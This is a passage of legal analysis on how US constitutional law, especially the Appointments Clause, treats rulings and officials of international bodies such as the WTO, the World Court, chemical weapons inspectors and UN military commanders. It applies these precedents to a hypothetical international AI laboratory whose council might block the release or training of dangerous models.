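Canada challenged the American softwood lumber duties before both NAFTA panels and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements. When Canada won before a NAFTA panel, an Act of Congress required the US agency to comply. Congress chose the opposite arrangement for WTO rulings. They can establish that the United States has broken a promise to other countries, but nothing changes in US law until a US official or Congress acts. Rulings of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague known as the World Court, work in much the same way. The WTO and World Court arrangements are both examples of adoption, and an AI project could copy their design.

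### How the WTO decides a dispute

Only governments can bring a WTO case. The complaining government first asks for talks. If the talks fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, to set up a panel. Brazil has reached this stage in a complaint about extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. Talks in September 2026 failed, and the United States opposed Brazil's first request for a panel on 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government can block a first request this way, but it cannot block a second one on its own.

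The panel hears both sides and reports on whether the disputed measure breaks a WTO agreement. Either side may appeal to the Appellate Body, which was designed as a standing tribunal of seven. The final report becomes an official ruling when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which it does unless its members agree by consensus not to. The losing government is then supposed to change the measure. If it does not, it can offer compensation, or the winner may retaliate with trade barriers.

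The appeal stage has not worked since December 2019, because the United States has refused to let the WTO replace Appellate Body members whose terms ended. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them. A losing government outside that group can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so the panel's report is not adopted.

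### How Congress kept the decision

Congress approved the WTO agreements in the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994. The Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court in *Corus Staal BV v. Department of Commerce*, a dispute over Dutch steel, explains how the Act deals with WTO rulings against the United States.

Section 102 gives no effect to any part of the agreements that conflicts with US law. It also bars everyone except the US government from challenging a federal agency's action on the ground that it breaks a WTO agreement. An official statement that Congress approved with the Act says that WTO reports "will not have any power to change U.S. law".

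Section 123 covers rulings against an agency's regulation or general practice. The agency may not change it until the US Trade Representative has consulted the agency, the relevant committees of Congress and private-sector advisers, and the public has had a chance to comment. The committees then have a set period to say whether they agree with the proposed change.

Section 129 covers WTO rulings against a particular US decision, such as a finding that one country's steel was dumped. After consultations, the Trade Representative "may" direct the Commerce Department to put a new decision into effect, "in whole or in part". The new decision applies only to goods that enter the country on or after the date the Trade Representative gives that direction, so importers do not get refunds of duties on earlier shipments. The Trade Representative may instead leave the old decision in place and offer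 the other country a different trade benefit.

Commerce has some freedom even when it does respond. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most trade cases, upheld the department's practice of reconsidering only the issues raised in the WTO dispute, according to vLex's *Federal Circuit Upholds Commerce's Limited Interpretation of Section 129 Authority*.

### *Corus Staal*: a steelmaker tries to use WTO rulings in court

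In December 2000 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Corus Staal, a Dutch company, was dumping hot-rolled steel in the United States. The department used a method called zeroing. Without zeroing, a shipment sold for $10 less than the company's home price is cancelled out by another sold for $10 more. Under zeroing, the second shipment counts as zero, so the $10 of dumping remains. Commerce calculated a dumping margin of 2.59 per cent for Corus. The company said that without zeroing the margin would have been minus 4.7 per cent and it would have owed no duty.

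The Appellate Body had found fault with zeroing, most directly in August 2004, when it held that Commerce had broken a WTO agreement by using the method in its investigation of Canadian lumber. The US statute neither required nor prohibited zeroing. Corus therefore invoked a rule from the 1804 *Charming Betsy* case that when a statute has more than one possible meaning, courts should prefer one that does not violate international law.

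In *Corus Staal BV v. Department of Commerce* (2005), the Federal Circuit sided with Commerce. It gave the lumber ruling no weight because nobody had adopted it through the procedure Congress set. The court reasoned that Congress had left it to the Trade Representative to decide whether and how far to comply, and that courts should not make a foreign policy decision that belongs to the elected branches.

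The court also relied on a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a court today would have to interpret the statute itself. It might find a WTO report helpful. The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Decisions* (2011) notes that courts have called such reports persuasive, though not binding. Section 102 would still prevent the report from changing the duty on its own.

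### *Medellín*: a President tries to enforce a World Court ruling

Texas sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murdering two teenage girls in 1993. A treaty on consular relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they did not. He first complained about this after his conviction, and the Texas courts held that he had waited too long.

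Mexico took the United States to the World Court over this and similar cases. In 2004 the court ruled that 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reconsidered, regardless of state rules about late claims. President George W. Bush then stated in a memorandum that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the ruling, but the highest criminal court in Texas refused.

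In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), six justices agreed that Texas did not have to comply with a World Court ruling. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the ruling obligated the United States under international law. But the United Nations Charter provides only that each member "undertakes to comply" with the World Court's decisions, which he read as a promise that the political branches would act later. If a country breaks that promise, the Charter's only remedy is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that the President and the Senate knew this when they joined, so they had kept the option of refusing, which automatic enforcement by judges would take away.

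Bush's memorandum failed for a different reason. Only Congress can turn a treaty promise of this kind into domestic law, and the President had no other power to make state courts reopen criminal cases. An official who wants to adopt an international ruling therefore needs authority under US law to do what it calls for.

Roberts wrote that Congress could pass a statute giving World Court judgments "wholesale effect", and that a treaty could do something similar if it was consistent with the Constitution. In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, McGinnis (2009) reads the decision as requiring US law to state clearly that a foreign body's rulings will bind. The justices did not consider whether such a statement would satisfy the Appointments Clause.

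### *NRDC v. EPA*: rules that member states make after joining

The WTO and the World Court mostly judge past conduct, but the council of a shared AI laboratory would also set rules for the future. The closest of these precedents is a dispute about a pesticide.

Methyl bromide, which farmers inject into soil before planting, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required developed countries to stop producing it by 2005, except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production for critical uses. The member countries decide this at annual meetings. Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant exemptions "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol.

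The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The members deadlocked at their first meeting. At a second, they approved 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced, and attached conditions, including that each country should take its existing stocks into account. The EPA authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the whole year's allowance. Its expert estimated that the newly produced pesticide would cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

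NRDC lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges held that the members' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Otherwise, they wrote, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. They avoided that constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments that members enforce through negotiation. Judge Raymond Randolph compared the decisions to an agreement among members of a fuel-saving treaty to set a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He wrote that nobody would think such an agreement had changed American traffic law.

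*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that the treaty clearly gave the members power to set exemptions and that the statute clearly told the EPA to respect the treaty. This is a fair criticism, because it is odd to say that the members' decision had no legal force when the Protocol allowed no exemption without it. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" and stressed that the members had filled a gap in the treaty instead of interpreting its words. The court's constitutional doubts do not bind later judges, since it did not have to resolve them, but they show how reluctant a court may be to find that Congress gave an international council binding power.

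### Why the appointments objection mostly falls away

None of the three courts decided a claim under the Appointments Clause, but the design they described makes such a claim hard to win, because an officer must exercise significant authority under US law. McGinnis and Shane suggest in *Article II, Section 2* that officers include, at a minimum, anyone whom Congress empowers to change the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislative branch. A WTO panelist cannot do that, because a WTO report does not change the import duty an American importer owes. The duty changes only if the Trade Representative, whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed, directs Commerce to change it.

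Requiring a US official to act before a ruling takes effect domestically also serves the Clause's purpose of showing the public whom to blame. McGinnis argues that if a ruling creates only an international obligation, the political branches are directly responsible for any change in domestic law. A steelworker who loses trade protection after a WTO case can hold the President's trade official responsible, but after a NAFTA panel ruling that official could truthfully say that the Commerce Department had no choice.

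Section 129 provides for adoption rather than just review, because the old duty stays in place if the Trade Representative does nothing. But adoption protects only the decisions it covers. Under *Freytag*, the director of an AI laboratory might still be an officer if he or she needed a US official's signature to release a model but could discipline federal scientists without one.

### Whether the US decision is a formality

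A critic might reply that an official under heavy international pressure will nearly always sign, so the foreign body really makes the decision. The legal scholar Edward Swaine has argued, in an article McGinnis cites, that international obligations can influence what the United States does even if they have no force in domestic law.

The record gives this reply some support. The United States wanted about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, got 8,942, and kept to that figure. Bush tried to carry out the World Court's ruling even though, a week after his memorandum, his administration withdrew from the agreement that had given the court jurisdiction. The United States would probably not have spent years blocking appointments to the Appellate Body if it could ignore adverse rulings without consequences.

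But the United States has also refused to comply, or complied only in part. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008 without the reconsideration the World Court had called for. At the WTO meeting in November 2026, the United States was still presenting status reports on a steel case Japan had won in 2001. The EPA stayed within the overall limit on methyl bromide but did not follow the conditions as NRDC understood them. The other countries did not start the Protocol's procedure against violators.

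McGinnis replies to Swaine that many foreign actions affect the United States but have no status in US law. A foreign central bank can influence American interest rates, for example, but nobody thinks its governor needs Senate confirmation. This seems legally right, because presidents often act under pressure from allies, markets and voters but still make the decisions themselves.

The critic has a better case when the law removes the official's choice. A statute might provide that the official "shall" approve every ruling, or a President might accept all future rulings in advance, as Reagan and Clinton did for the trade panels. An official who had one hour to consider a technical ruling, without access to the evidence, would also have little choice in practice, though it is less clear that a court would intervene.

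### An example: a council rules against releasing a model

Suppose the council of the example project votes nine to three that the laboratory must not release a new model, because tests show it can help attackers disable power grids. In the founding agreement, each member state "undertakes to comply" with the council's rulings. Under the US statute that funds the laboratory, the Secretary of Energy "may", after considering a ruling, order the laboratory to withhold a model.

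The vote alone does not change anyone's duties under US law. The Secretary receives the test results and the council's reasons, hears from the laboratory's scientists, and decides whether to order the staff to withhold the model. If the Secretary signs the order, the staff must obey it because it comes from a Senate-confirmed US official. If the Secretary refuses, the laboratory may release the model. The United States may then have broken its promise, and the other governments can protest, demand compensation or stop paying for the laboratory.

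Delay matters more here than in a trade dispute. If the Trade Representative takes six months to respond to a ruling, some importers pay too much duty. If the laboratory publishes a dangerous model while the Secretary is still deciding, nobody can recall the copies. Congress could provide that a council vote automatically freezes the release, but then the vote would have legal effect, and the council would have at least temporary power over a federal laboratory. Requiring the Secretary's signature before any release would be safer. The council's ruling would then be advice not to sign, and the model would stay inside the laboratory while the Secretary considered that advice.

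Small changes to the statute could undo this protection. If it says the Secretary "shall" carry out the council's rulings, the council has the same kind of power as a NAFTA panel. If it lets the laboratory release a model only to the extent that the council permits, it resembles the statute in the methyl bromide case. A court might again treat such decisions as political commitments, which would leave the other members with less control than they thought they had negotiated. Or it might find the wording too clear for that reading and have to decide whether the arrangement is constitutional.

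The Secretary also needs legal authority to carry out the ruling, as *Medellín* shows. That authority should be easy to find when the ruling concerns a federal laboratory in the Secretary's own department. The D.C. Circuit noted that the executive branch may make international agreements that limit its own conduct, within the bounds of statutes and treaties. But if the council objected to a private company's model, the Secretary would need a separate power from Congress to order the company to withhold it.

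Adoption suits decisions about releasing models because they are important and fairly rare. Adoption would be much harder to apply to a director-general's daily orders, since no Secretary could seriously consider every staff assignment and request for computing time.

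## Chemical weapons inspectors and the Justice Department's changing definition of an office

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that the United States ratified in 1997, lets international inspectors enter a private chemical plant on American soil, question its staff and take samples. The President does not appoint them. They carry out inspections themselves, whereas a trade panel or the World Court rules on a dispute and leaves others to act on the ruling, so the inspectors are a closer parallel to a director-general who runs a laboratory from day to day.

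Whether the Appointments Clause covers the treaty's inspectors depends on what counts as an office, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) changed its definition twice between 1989 and 2007. Under its 1989 view, the inspectors would probably have needed an appointment that satisfied the Clause. In 1996 OLC concluded that the Clause did not apply to them, but their status is uncertain again under the definition it adopted in 2007.

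### What the inspectors may do

The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The ban is hard to police because an ordinary chemical plant can switch to making weapons, and a violator needs little space. A laboratory of 1,600 square feet could make a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year, according to John Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998). The treaty therefore created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose staff, the Technical Secretariat, inspect private companies as well as government sites.

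Routine inspections cover plants that handle certain chemicals. A plant that makes a substance with a history of use as a weapon gets regular visits and monitoring, but the United States has perhaps a few dozen of these. The Secretariat inspects only a random selection of the plants that make a wide range of organic chemicals. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the United States had more than 10,000 such sites.

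A member state can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any location in another member's territory, even one with no connection to chemicals. There is no limit on the number of challenges. The Organisation's Executive Council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and only if it considers the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty.

Once at the site, the team has a "right to unimpeded access". Its members may interview employees, collect samples, inspect records, take photographs and bring in their own testing equipment. Officials of the host country may watch some inspections but may not impede them. The host may protect sensitive installations and unrelated confidential information. In a challenge inspection, it may also take account of its own constitutional rules on searches, but it may not use them to hide a violation. Yoo thought it unclear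 how that last provision would work.

Congress had to supply the penalties for obstructing the inspectors. Under a bill pending when Yoo wrote, it would be illegal to refuse them entry or to "disrupt, delay or otherwise impede" their work, and federal courts could order a company to comply.

### Yoo's argument

Yoo, then a law professor at Berkeley, had testified about the Convention before a Senate subcommittee. He read *Buckley* to mean that anyone with significant authority under federal law must be appointed under the Clause, whoever employs them. He then argued that the inspectors have such authority, because they decide what to examine inside a private plant and federal law requires the owner to cooperate. Yoo saw no real difference between this and the power of federal agents to enter a building against the owner's wishes, which also comes from federal law. An inspection could also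 lead to punishment, since the legislation would penalize violations of the Convention that the inspectors discovered.

He objected just as strongly to how the Secretariat chose its targets. American police normally need a warrant, a judge can refuse it, and a court can exclude evidence from an unlawful search. The Secretariat did not have to explain why it had chosen a plant, and it chose some at random. Apart from an optional warrant procedure, no American official could review the choice.

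Finally, nobody in the US government could discipline these officials. The President could not dismiss an inspector, and Congress could not cut the Secretariat's funding to stop abuses. If an inspector stole a company's trade secrets, the company would struggle to recover its losses, because the treaty gives inspectors immunity and the federal statute on wrongs by government employees does not cover them. Yoo concluded that American voters would have no way to influence officials who were using federal power against them.

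The President and the Senate had approved the treaty, so neither had taken appointments away from the other. Yoo relied instead on the Supreme Court's concern about branches giving away their own appointment power. The justices wrote in *Freytag* that "[n]either Congress nor the Executive can agree to waive this structural protection". In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), a case about military judges, Justice David Souter added that no branch may "abdicate its Appointments Clause duties".

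The argument is weaker on whether an inspector holds a continuing position. Yoo dismissed *Germaine* and *Auffmordt* as cases about people with only a ministerial or advisory role. That is hard to reconcile with *Auffmordt*, in which the merchant appraiser took part in a valuation that the importer could not reopen. A better reply would have been that the Secretariat is a permanent body, and its power to choose American sites does not end with any one visit.

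### State officials and private plaintiffs

Yoo recounts that at the 1996 Senate hearing, OLC answered that the Clause applies only to people who already hold a federal government job. Yoo replied that Congress could then escape the Clause by choosing outsiders. It could have given the Federal Election Commission's powers to Common Cause, a private campaign group, or let the American Bar Association run courts-martial. He argued that it would be strange if giving power to people further from the President's control removed the constitutional problem.

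State officials have helped enforce federal law since the early republic without an Article II appointment, and a critic could cite them as a counterexample. Yoo gave two reasons why they differ from the inspectors. State officials answer to American voters, though only those of one state, and they generally use the powers of their state office. A state police officer who searches a house for drugs relies on state law for the right to enter, even if a federal prosecutor later uses the evidence. An international inspector has no such power of his own.

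Private plaintiffs who sue under federal statutes also advance federal policy, and they decide for themselves whether to bring a case. In Yoo's view, they act on their own behalf as citizens. He said much the same of airlines that search luggage and utilities that check their equipment on a customer's land. These companies rely on the common law or a contract, whereas the inspectors provide the plant owner no service that would give them a right to enter.

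Yoo drew two possible limits on the Clause from these examples. The Clause might cover only people with discretion under federal law to affect the rights of private parties. Or it might cover only core functions of government, such as war, treaty-making and law enforcement, but not the running of a railway. The inspectors fell within the Clause under either limit.

An international director of a federal AI laboratory would have a better case than the inspectors, because the director would mostly instruct government scientists, and research is less central to government than searching for evidence of crime. This advantage would shrink if the project's council also sent inspectors into private data centres or could stop a company from releasing its own model.

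### Yoo's fixes and the 1998 Act

Yoo preferred to rely on consent, with the Secretariat signing an agreement with each plant so that the Secretariat's right to enter would come from a contract instead of a federal command. This could work for routine visits, but not for a challenge inspection of an unwilling owner. He also considered two alternatives. Congress could reduce owners' legal right to exclude inspectors, but it might then owe compensation for taking property. Or it could let the Secretariat sue for entry, but inspections would then lose the speed and secrecy that the treaty needs.

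Yoo's last proposal would let the inspectors keep their power to search but bar prosecutors from using the resulting evidence against the owner. The United States and other governments could still use it to show a breach of the treaty. Yoo thought this might satisfy the Clause because it would separate fact-finding for the treaty from enforcing American criminal law.

In May 1997 the Senate passed a bill that required the government to ask the owner's permission for an inspection and to get a warrant if the owner refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 kept that approach. Under the Act, the US government must authorise every inspection, and federal escorts, including an FBI agent, accompany the international team. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause,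 for a challenge inspection. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful, and the President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

The Act answers much of Yoo's objection. When an owner resists, an American judge authorizes entry at the request of American officials, who then accompany the inspectors. But the Secretariat still selects the sites, and the United States has promised other countries that it will let the inspectors in. A warrant may also be a weak check. The House bill that Yoo examined would have required the official who received a request to issue the warrant once an affidavit showed that the treaty was in force and covered the site, that the government had followed the procedures, and that the inspection would be reasonable. The government would also have had to explain the basis for selecting the site, but the bill did not make a good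 reason a condition for the warrant.

### From "anyone" to federal employees

William Barr set out the broadest reading of the Clause in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Common Legislative Encroachments On Executive Branch Authority* (1989). He wrote that "anyone" who exercises significant authority under US law is an officer. He also described the transfer of executive power to people outside the executive branch as "one of the gravest new threats". His main example was a statute that lets private citizens sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 per cent of the money they recover. He did not discuss international bodies.

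Barr also considered it unconstitutional for a law to make the President choose from a list of names supplied by people who had not been properly appointed. He thought that whoever drew up such a list would be exercising significant authority. On that view, the member states of an AI laboratory could suggest candidates for director-general but could not draw up a binding list, however long.

OLC had moved away from Barr's definition by 1995, when it approved binding arbitration, reasoning that arbitrators are not federal employees. It turned this into a general rule in a memorandum of 7 May 1996, the day before it issued an opinion on placing US troops under United Nations control. A law journal later reprinted the memorandum, written by OLC head Walter Dellinger, as Dellinger (2000), *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress*. Under Dellinger's rule, the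 Clause applies to someone only if they hold a position of employment, the position is within the federal government, and it carries significant authority.

Dellinger pointed out that the commissioners in *Buckley* undoubtedly had federal jobs, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide what the Clause means for outsiders. If *Buckley* covered everyone with significant authority, it would have silently overruled *Germaine* and *Auffmordt*, even though the justices cited both with approval. He also noted that in 1985 the Court had upheld binding arbitration by private individuals without mentioning the Clause. OLC withdrew the conclusions about the Clause that it had reached in four earlier opinions, including the one on fraud suits.

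Dellinger repeated OLC's 1995 view that members of international bodies are outside the Appointments Clause unless they represent the United States. This exemption clearly covers the inspectors, because they work for the Technical Secretariat. He also thought there was historical support for exempting even the US representatives if the body was temporary.

He accepted that a law giving away federal power might still be unconstitutional even if the Appointments Clause did not apply. It might violate the non-delegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand over its authority, or the general separation of powers. This partly answers Yoo's example of Common Cause. Giving a private group the Election Commission's powers might well be unlawful, but not because of the Appointments Clause.

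Congress also could not avoid the Clause by calling a federal body private. Dellinger relied on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, although Congress had declared by statute that it was not. The government had created Amtrak for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its board. A shared AI laboratory in which other countries chose most of the council would be harder to classify, because the United States might have created it without controlling it.

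Even so, the Clause would probably apply if the Department of Energy employed the director-general, but it might not apply to the same person with the same powers if an international organisation were the employer. That is an odd result for a rule about accountability, and it gives some support to Yoo's complaint.

### The 2007 definition

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) abandoned the employment requirement in April 2007, when its acting head, Steven Bradbury, signed *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause*. The opinion defines an office as a continuing position that carries part of the federal government's sovereign power. Anyone who holds such a position needs a proper appointment, whether or not they are a federal employee.

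Bradbury argued that a test based on modern employment did not fit the founding period. Most early federal officers received no salary from the government and lived on fees. A consul charged two dollars to authenticate a declaration and 25 cents to administer an oath. The employment test was also easy to evade, because Congress could hire a contractor to supervise the Justice Department and then deny that it had created the office of Attorney General.

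OLC defines sovereign power as power that the government lawfully gives someone to bind other people, or the government itself, for the public benefit. It includes the power to make arrests, seize property, issue regulations and licences, spend public money, command troops and represent the country abroad. As early as 1700, lawyers for the Crown argued in an English case that a man holds an office if he "hath to do with another's affairs against his will, and without his leave". That description fits an inspector who comes to inspect a chemical company against its will.

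Unlike Dellinger, Bradbury did not think an officer needed independent discretion. Early customs inspectors and court clerks had little freedom in their work but were still officers. On this view, a director-general could not avoid the Clause by showing that the council's rules settled every decision in advance.

### Binding until reversed, or no force until approved

The 2007 definition depends largely on when a decision acquires legal force, a point OLC took from an 1822 opinion by the judges of Maine's highest court. An officer's act binds other people as soon as the officer performs it, although it can be corrected later through the proper legal procedure. The act of a mere agent generally has no legal force until an officer or the legislature gives it a "subsequent sanction".

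In the early customs service, for example, a junior revenue officer decided how to classify imported goods. The importer could appeal twice, the second time to the Treasury Secretary, but if the importer did not appeal, the classification stood. OLC concluded that the junior officer had sovereign power despite the possibility of appeal. An outside expert who examined the same goods and recommended a classification would not have had that power, because the importer would owe nothing until an officer accepted the recommendation.

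The customs officer's decision was subject to review, while the expert's recommendation would need a superior to adopt it. A superior might read both with equal care, but if the superior did not act, the officer's decision would still take effect and the expert's recommendation would not.

Suppose the director-general of the example project wants to stop a training run because the model has begun to show dangerous abilities. If the staff must stop at once and the Secretary of Energy has thirty days to reverse the order, the order binds until reversed. The Secretary is then reviewing the director-general's decision, which suggests that the director-general holds an office. If the run continues until the Secretary signs the order, the director-general has only made a recommendation, which the Secretary adopts by signing. A rule that made the recommendation final after thirty days of silence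 would still be a form of review, because the order would take effect without the Secretary adopting it.

The word "subsequent" may also matter, because it suggests that an official should approve a decision after it is made. That counts against the orders in which Reagan and Clinton accepted trade panel rulings in advance. OLC did not discuss those orders in 2007, so this is an inference from its language.

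Adoption could be too slow to stop a dangerous training run. The project could reduce the delay by having a properly appointed US officer on duty at all times with power to stop a run on the director-general's advice.

### Advisers, contractors and caretakers

Advisers fall outside the 2007 definition even if they are very influential. OLC relied partly on a 2002 letter by Yoo, who had joined OLC by then. He had advised that the President could give advisers substantial practical authority to coordinate policy among agencies, as long as they had no legal power over any agency. OLC added that even in 1989, when it read the Clause most broadly, it had accepted that people in purely advisory roles need no Article II appointment. Members of an AI council that only makes recommendations therefore need no such appointment under any definition OLC has used since 1989.

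Contractors are usually outside the Clause because they sell goods or services and do not govern anyone. In 1806 Representative John Randolph asked the House to declare that government contractors were officers and so could not sit in Congress. The House overwhelmingly refused, and one opponent complained that the proposal would make an officer of a man who sold the House paper and quills. On this reasoning, the United States could hire an international organisation to build a data centre or test a model.

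But the Appointments Clause still applies to someone working under a contract if they have continuing sovereign power. It would cover the organisation's director, for example, if the contract let the director award federal grants or issue binding rules.

The treatment of government property is most relevant to the example project's facilities. The Maine judges had decided that an agent responsible for preserving timber on public land was not an officer, because he only looked after the land, under regulations that the governor could change. OLC concluded from this that some management of government property is proprietary, meaning that the manager does what any owner might do and exercises no sovereign power.

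This exception is fairly narrow. OLC counted the powers to set rules for public access to government property, sign contracts, and spend public funds as sovereign. A director-general who kept the computers running and allocated time on them under the Secretary's rules would resemble the timber agent. One who wrote the rules for deciding which outside researchers could use the machines, or who controlled the laboratory's appropriation, would look much more like an officer.

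Decisions to train or release a model have no close match in OLC's examples. The argument that the laboratory is only deciding what to do with its own property is reasonably convincing for a small experiment. It is much less so for the release of a powerful model, because OLC's examples of work that outsiders may do, such as mail and building maintenance, involve no significant policymaking. The Supreme Court was also cautious about this kind of argument in 1928, when it described voting government-owned shares as proprietary but declined to let that decide a separation-of-powers case.

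### What remains open for international officials

Under the 2007 definition, working for an international employer no longer exempts someone from the Clause. The chemical weapons inspectors probably exercise sovereign power when they search a plant against its owner's will, although the 1998 Act lets the government argue that this power belongs to the judge and the American escorts. It is less clear whether their positions count as continuing. Each visit is short, and a particular inspector may never come to the United States, but the posts last and other people will take over the same duties. OLC reaffirmed that binding arbitration is ordinarily lawful because the arbitrators serve only temporarily, but that reason applies poorly to a permanent inspectorate.

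A full-time director-general's post would be even harder to describe as temporary, so the argument that it is not an office would have to rest on sovereign power. A short appointment might not avoid the problem. Under a further OLC opinion of 16 January 2025, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, a new temporary post may count as continuing if an officer has historically performed its duties and a single position would go on performing them largely without interruption. Congress therefore could not safely take an existing US officer's duties, give them to an international director for one year and call the job temporary. Duties that nobody in government has performed before, as many at an AI laboratory would be, should raise less difficulty on this point.

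In 2007, OLC deliberately did not consider either the other constitutional limits on giving power to people outside the federal government or the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. An international official might therefore fall outside the Appointments Clause and still hold power unlawfully.

OLC also did not decide whether a treaty can create a US office, or whether a post created only by treaty is for that reason not a US office. Attorney General Griggs had suggested in 1900 that arbitrators who served two foreign nations did not exercise any American sovereignty. OLC mentioned this view but did not need to rely on it, because the arbitrators had no continuing duties. The question would have to be answered for an international director-general, because the member states might create the post by agreement and Congress might then order federal staff to obey whoever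 held it.

In its 2007 opinion, OLC rejected the employment test behind Dellinger's statement that members of international bodies are generally outside the Clause, but it did not expressly withdraw the statement. It also continued to rely on the Jay Treaty commissioners as evidence that temporary arbitrators are not officers. A government lawyer could still argue with some confidence that members of an international claims commission are outside the Clause. The opinion offers little support for the same argument about a permanent official whose orders bind Americans until someone reverses them.

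## US troops under foreign commanders

American soldiers have taken orders in both world wars, in the Gulf War and on United Nations (UN) missions from foreign generals who were not appointed as US officers. This is the closest precedent for an international director who gives daily orders to US government staff, because a foreign general tells American units what to do and where, while trade panelists and chemical weapons inspectors do not supervise federal employees.

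The Justice Department has defended the practice under presidents of both parties, and a federal judge who considered the Appointments Clause ruled for the government. Their reasons depend heavily on features of military missions that a permanent civilian laboratory would lack.

### Command and operational control

Command of US forces covers everything from battle orders to pay, promotion, discipline and medical care. Operational control is the part of command that gives an officer authority to direct assigned units in a particular mission, usually for a set time. The United States lends operational control to foreign officers but keeps command.

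President Bill Clinton set out the terms in Presidential Decision Directive 25, signed on 3 May 1994. According to the public summary, the White House's *President Clinton Signs New Peacekeeping Policy* (1994), a UN commander may assign tasks to US units that the President has already deployed and that US officers lead. The commander may not change the mission or send the troops outside the area the President agreed to. The commander also may not split up units, divide their supplies, punish or promote anyone, or change how a unit is organised.

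The United States can also withdraw its troops at any time and do whatever it thinks necessary to protect them. American commanders report separately to their own superiors, so Washington does not depend on the foreign commander for information. An American commander who receives an order that is illegal, or that falls outside the mandate the United States accepted, first tries to settle the matter with the UN commander and, if that fails, refers the order to higher US authorities. The declassified directive, published as the White House's *U.S. Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994), adds that US units stay under American administrative control for discipline and evaluation.

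These safeguards are not a veto over every order. The directive does not provide for referring an order merely because it seems unwise. The White House also stressed that it had "no intention" of using the conditions to undermine the UN commander. A foreign general with operational control therefore has real power over what American soldiers do each day.

### From the Western Front to Macedonia

In 1918 General John Pershing, who led the American forces in France, offered his troops to the French general Ferdinand Foch. The Justice Department's *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996) quotes Pershing as telling Foch, "[A]ll that we have are yours; use them as you wish." Foch received less control than this. The Allied governments assigned him to coordinate their armies, and Pershing blocked a French and British plan to use newly arrived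 Americans as replacements in Allied units. About two million Americans served under Foch's overall coordination. They were meant to stay in large units under American command, although French and British corps commanders sometimes directed whole American divisions.

Pershing's arrangement was one of at least seventeen operations between 1900 and 2001 in which the United States put troops under a foreign commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping*. British generals directed American units in Italy and Normandy during the Second World War. In 1965 a Brazilian general led a mostly American force in the Dominican Republic, and in 1991 an American brigade fought Iraq under a French division.

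In Somalia in 1993, the United States put 3,000 logistics troops under a Turkish general, who had an American deputy, but kept its 9,000 combat troops solely under American officers. Similarly, under Clinton's directive a year later, the larger the American role, the less likely a UN commander was to have operational control. The Congressional Research Service says the United States had "virtual veto power" over the choice of top commander for any UN operation its troops joined.

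As of 2001, every Supreme Allied Commander of NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and European countries, had been an American, according to the Congressional Research Service. By custom, the same general also commands US forces in Europe, and so holds a US office as well as an international one. German and British generals at lower levels would command large American formations in wartime, so NATO is a precedent for placing Americans under foreign supervisors, but not under a foreign chief.

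Foreign command became controversial in the 1990s, when the United States began putting more troops under UN commanders. In 1995 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict the practice, but the Senate did not. Clinton vetoed a defence bill partly because it contained a similar restriction.

### The Justice Department's 1996 opinion

The next attempt, H.R. 3308, would have cut off Defense Department money for any unit under the UN's operational or tactical control if the senior commander was not an active-duty US officer. It exempted NATO operations. The President could waive the ban by certifying, fifteen days in advance, that the arrangement served national security, and by sending Congress a report on eleven subjects. In an emergency, the President could submit both up to 48 hours after the UN took control.

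OLC head Walter Dellinger advised on 8 May 1996 that the bill was unconstitutional. He argued mainly that because the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, the President alone chooses who directs US forces in the field. He relied on *Fleming v. Page* (1850), in which the Supreme Court said the President may employ the forces in the way "he may deem most effectual". Dellinger accepted that Congress can set general rules for the military, but said it cannot use them to control who leads a particular mission.

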